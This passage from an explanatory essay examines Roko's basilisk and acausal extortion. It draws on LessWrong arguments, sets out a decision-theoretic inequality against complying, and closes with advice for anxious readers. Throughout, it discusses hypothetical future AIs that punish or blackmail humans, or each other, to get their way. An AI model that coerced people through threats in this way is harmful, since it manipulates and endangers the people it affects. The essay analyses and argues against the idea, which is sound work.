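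The strongest objections to the basilisk are about what humans can know, so they may not apply to other agents. Another commenter on Raemon's post agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen once advanced AI exists. Two AI systems might be able to predict each other well, and under the folk theorem for program games, blackmail can succeed between programs that read each other's code. No one has therefore shown that acausal threats can never work.

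### Opposite demands

A target who wanted to comply would still have to know what the threatener wanted. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* reports an argument by the LessWrong user Interstice, who expects that many different AIs could arise and compete for influence over the people who might create them. Helping to create one could make another less likely to exist. Some might also commit to punishing anyone who gave in to a rival.

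Let p_refuse be the chance that some agent punishes the target for refusing a particular demand, and p_comply the chance that one punishes her for complying with it. If the harm is L in both cases, and complying costs her c, she should comply only if

(p_refuse − p_comply) × L > c

If the threatened harm is a billion times worse than the cost of complying, the target should comply when punishment for refusing is more likely than punishment for complying by over one chance in a billion. But if punishment for complying is more likely by the same margin, a target who complies bears that cost and also increases her expected loss from punishment by at least as much. Nobody can estimate the behaviour of unknown minds that precisely. The argument doesn't require the two probabilities to be exactly equal, because a target who doesn't know which is larger can't tell whether complying would make her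 safer.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that agents that can compete in this way should also be able to cooperate, so they might settle on one demand. But agents that cooperate that well might equally agree not to extort anyone. Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes at length, expects that distant civilisations would mostly develop shared norms instead of bargaining one to one. The dissenting post doubts that such norms would protect humans, who may be too unsophisticated to help make them. Both views are guesses about minds that nobody has observed, and neither identifies anything a worried person could do for protection.

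### Imagining an agent and predicting it

Much of the fear seems to come from treating a vivid picture of an agent as a prediction of what it would do. If someone draws a calculator and writes a number on its display, that number doesn't depend on what a working calculator would show. Similarly, a person can imagine a vengeful AI in detail without that image depending on the policy of any AI that will ever exist. Bob could influence Alice only because she had his actual code.

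Raemon writes that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count as simulating it, and that making a specific deal with one would probably take at least a planet-sized brain. The planet-sized brain is more a figure of speech than an estimate. Critch's view weakens Raemon's argument, because he thinks agents could reach agreements through short proofs about each other, without running simulations. One anxious reader found this idea more frightening than the original. But a proof about how an agent will behave has to start from facts about how it makes decisions, and nobody has such facts about an AI that doesn't exist yet.

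Learning about decision theory doesn't change this. Another reader of the post pointed out that understanding a decision theory, even very deeply, is different from implementing it. Reading about FDT doesn't make someone's choices follow it, and it doesn't help her predict what a particular AI would do.

Some people worry instead that they might be inside a simulation. *Is acausal extortion possible* suggests that an AI extorter could simulate a target so many times that she couldn't be sure she was the original. The punishment could then reach her even if the AI appeared long after the original had died. But the AI would gain from running these simulations and punishing the people in them only if the original's choice depended on whether it would do so, and the possibility of being simulated doesn't help her predict that. One reply calls the barriers to knowledge in such cases "severe".

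People often compare the basilisk with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a small sum and threatens a harm so vast that paying seems worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* fairly objects that a superintelligent AI is much more likely to exist than a mugger with magic powers. But whether to give in depends on how much more likely the AI is to punish people for refusing than for complying.

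### If the idea is frightening

Someone who worries about the basilisk doesn't need to do anything about it, such as give money, help build an AI or answer every version of the argument. Reading about the basilisk has not put them in danger, because it has not enabled them to predict such an agent. The remaining uncertainty is no reason to comply, since nobody can tell whether complying would raise or lower the risk.

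A policy of refusing doesn't require a vow made before hearing the argument. People who fear that it is now too late to commit themselves can still follow the policy simply by not doing what the threatener wants.

Raemon, who helps moderate LessWrong, wrote that about once a month a new user arrived with this fear. Explanations rarely satisfied them, because each answer led to another "but what if". Raemon thought many were caught in a loop of anxiety that further study would only strengthen, and suggested finding another interest, sleeping, exercising and spending time with friends. A worried person could also ask a friend to take the subject seriously for one or two conversations, so that they could then move on. For persistent and intrusive fears, Raemon recommended a therapist, or a psychiatrist who could check for anxiety or depression. These suggestions were first guesses, since Raemon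 had not seen anyone who was very worried stop worrying. But Raemon knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously, weren't worried about extortion, and mostly got on with their lives.
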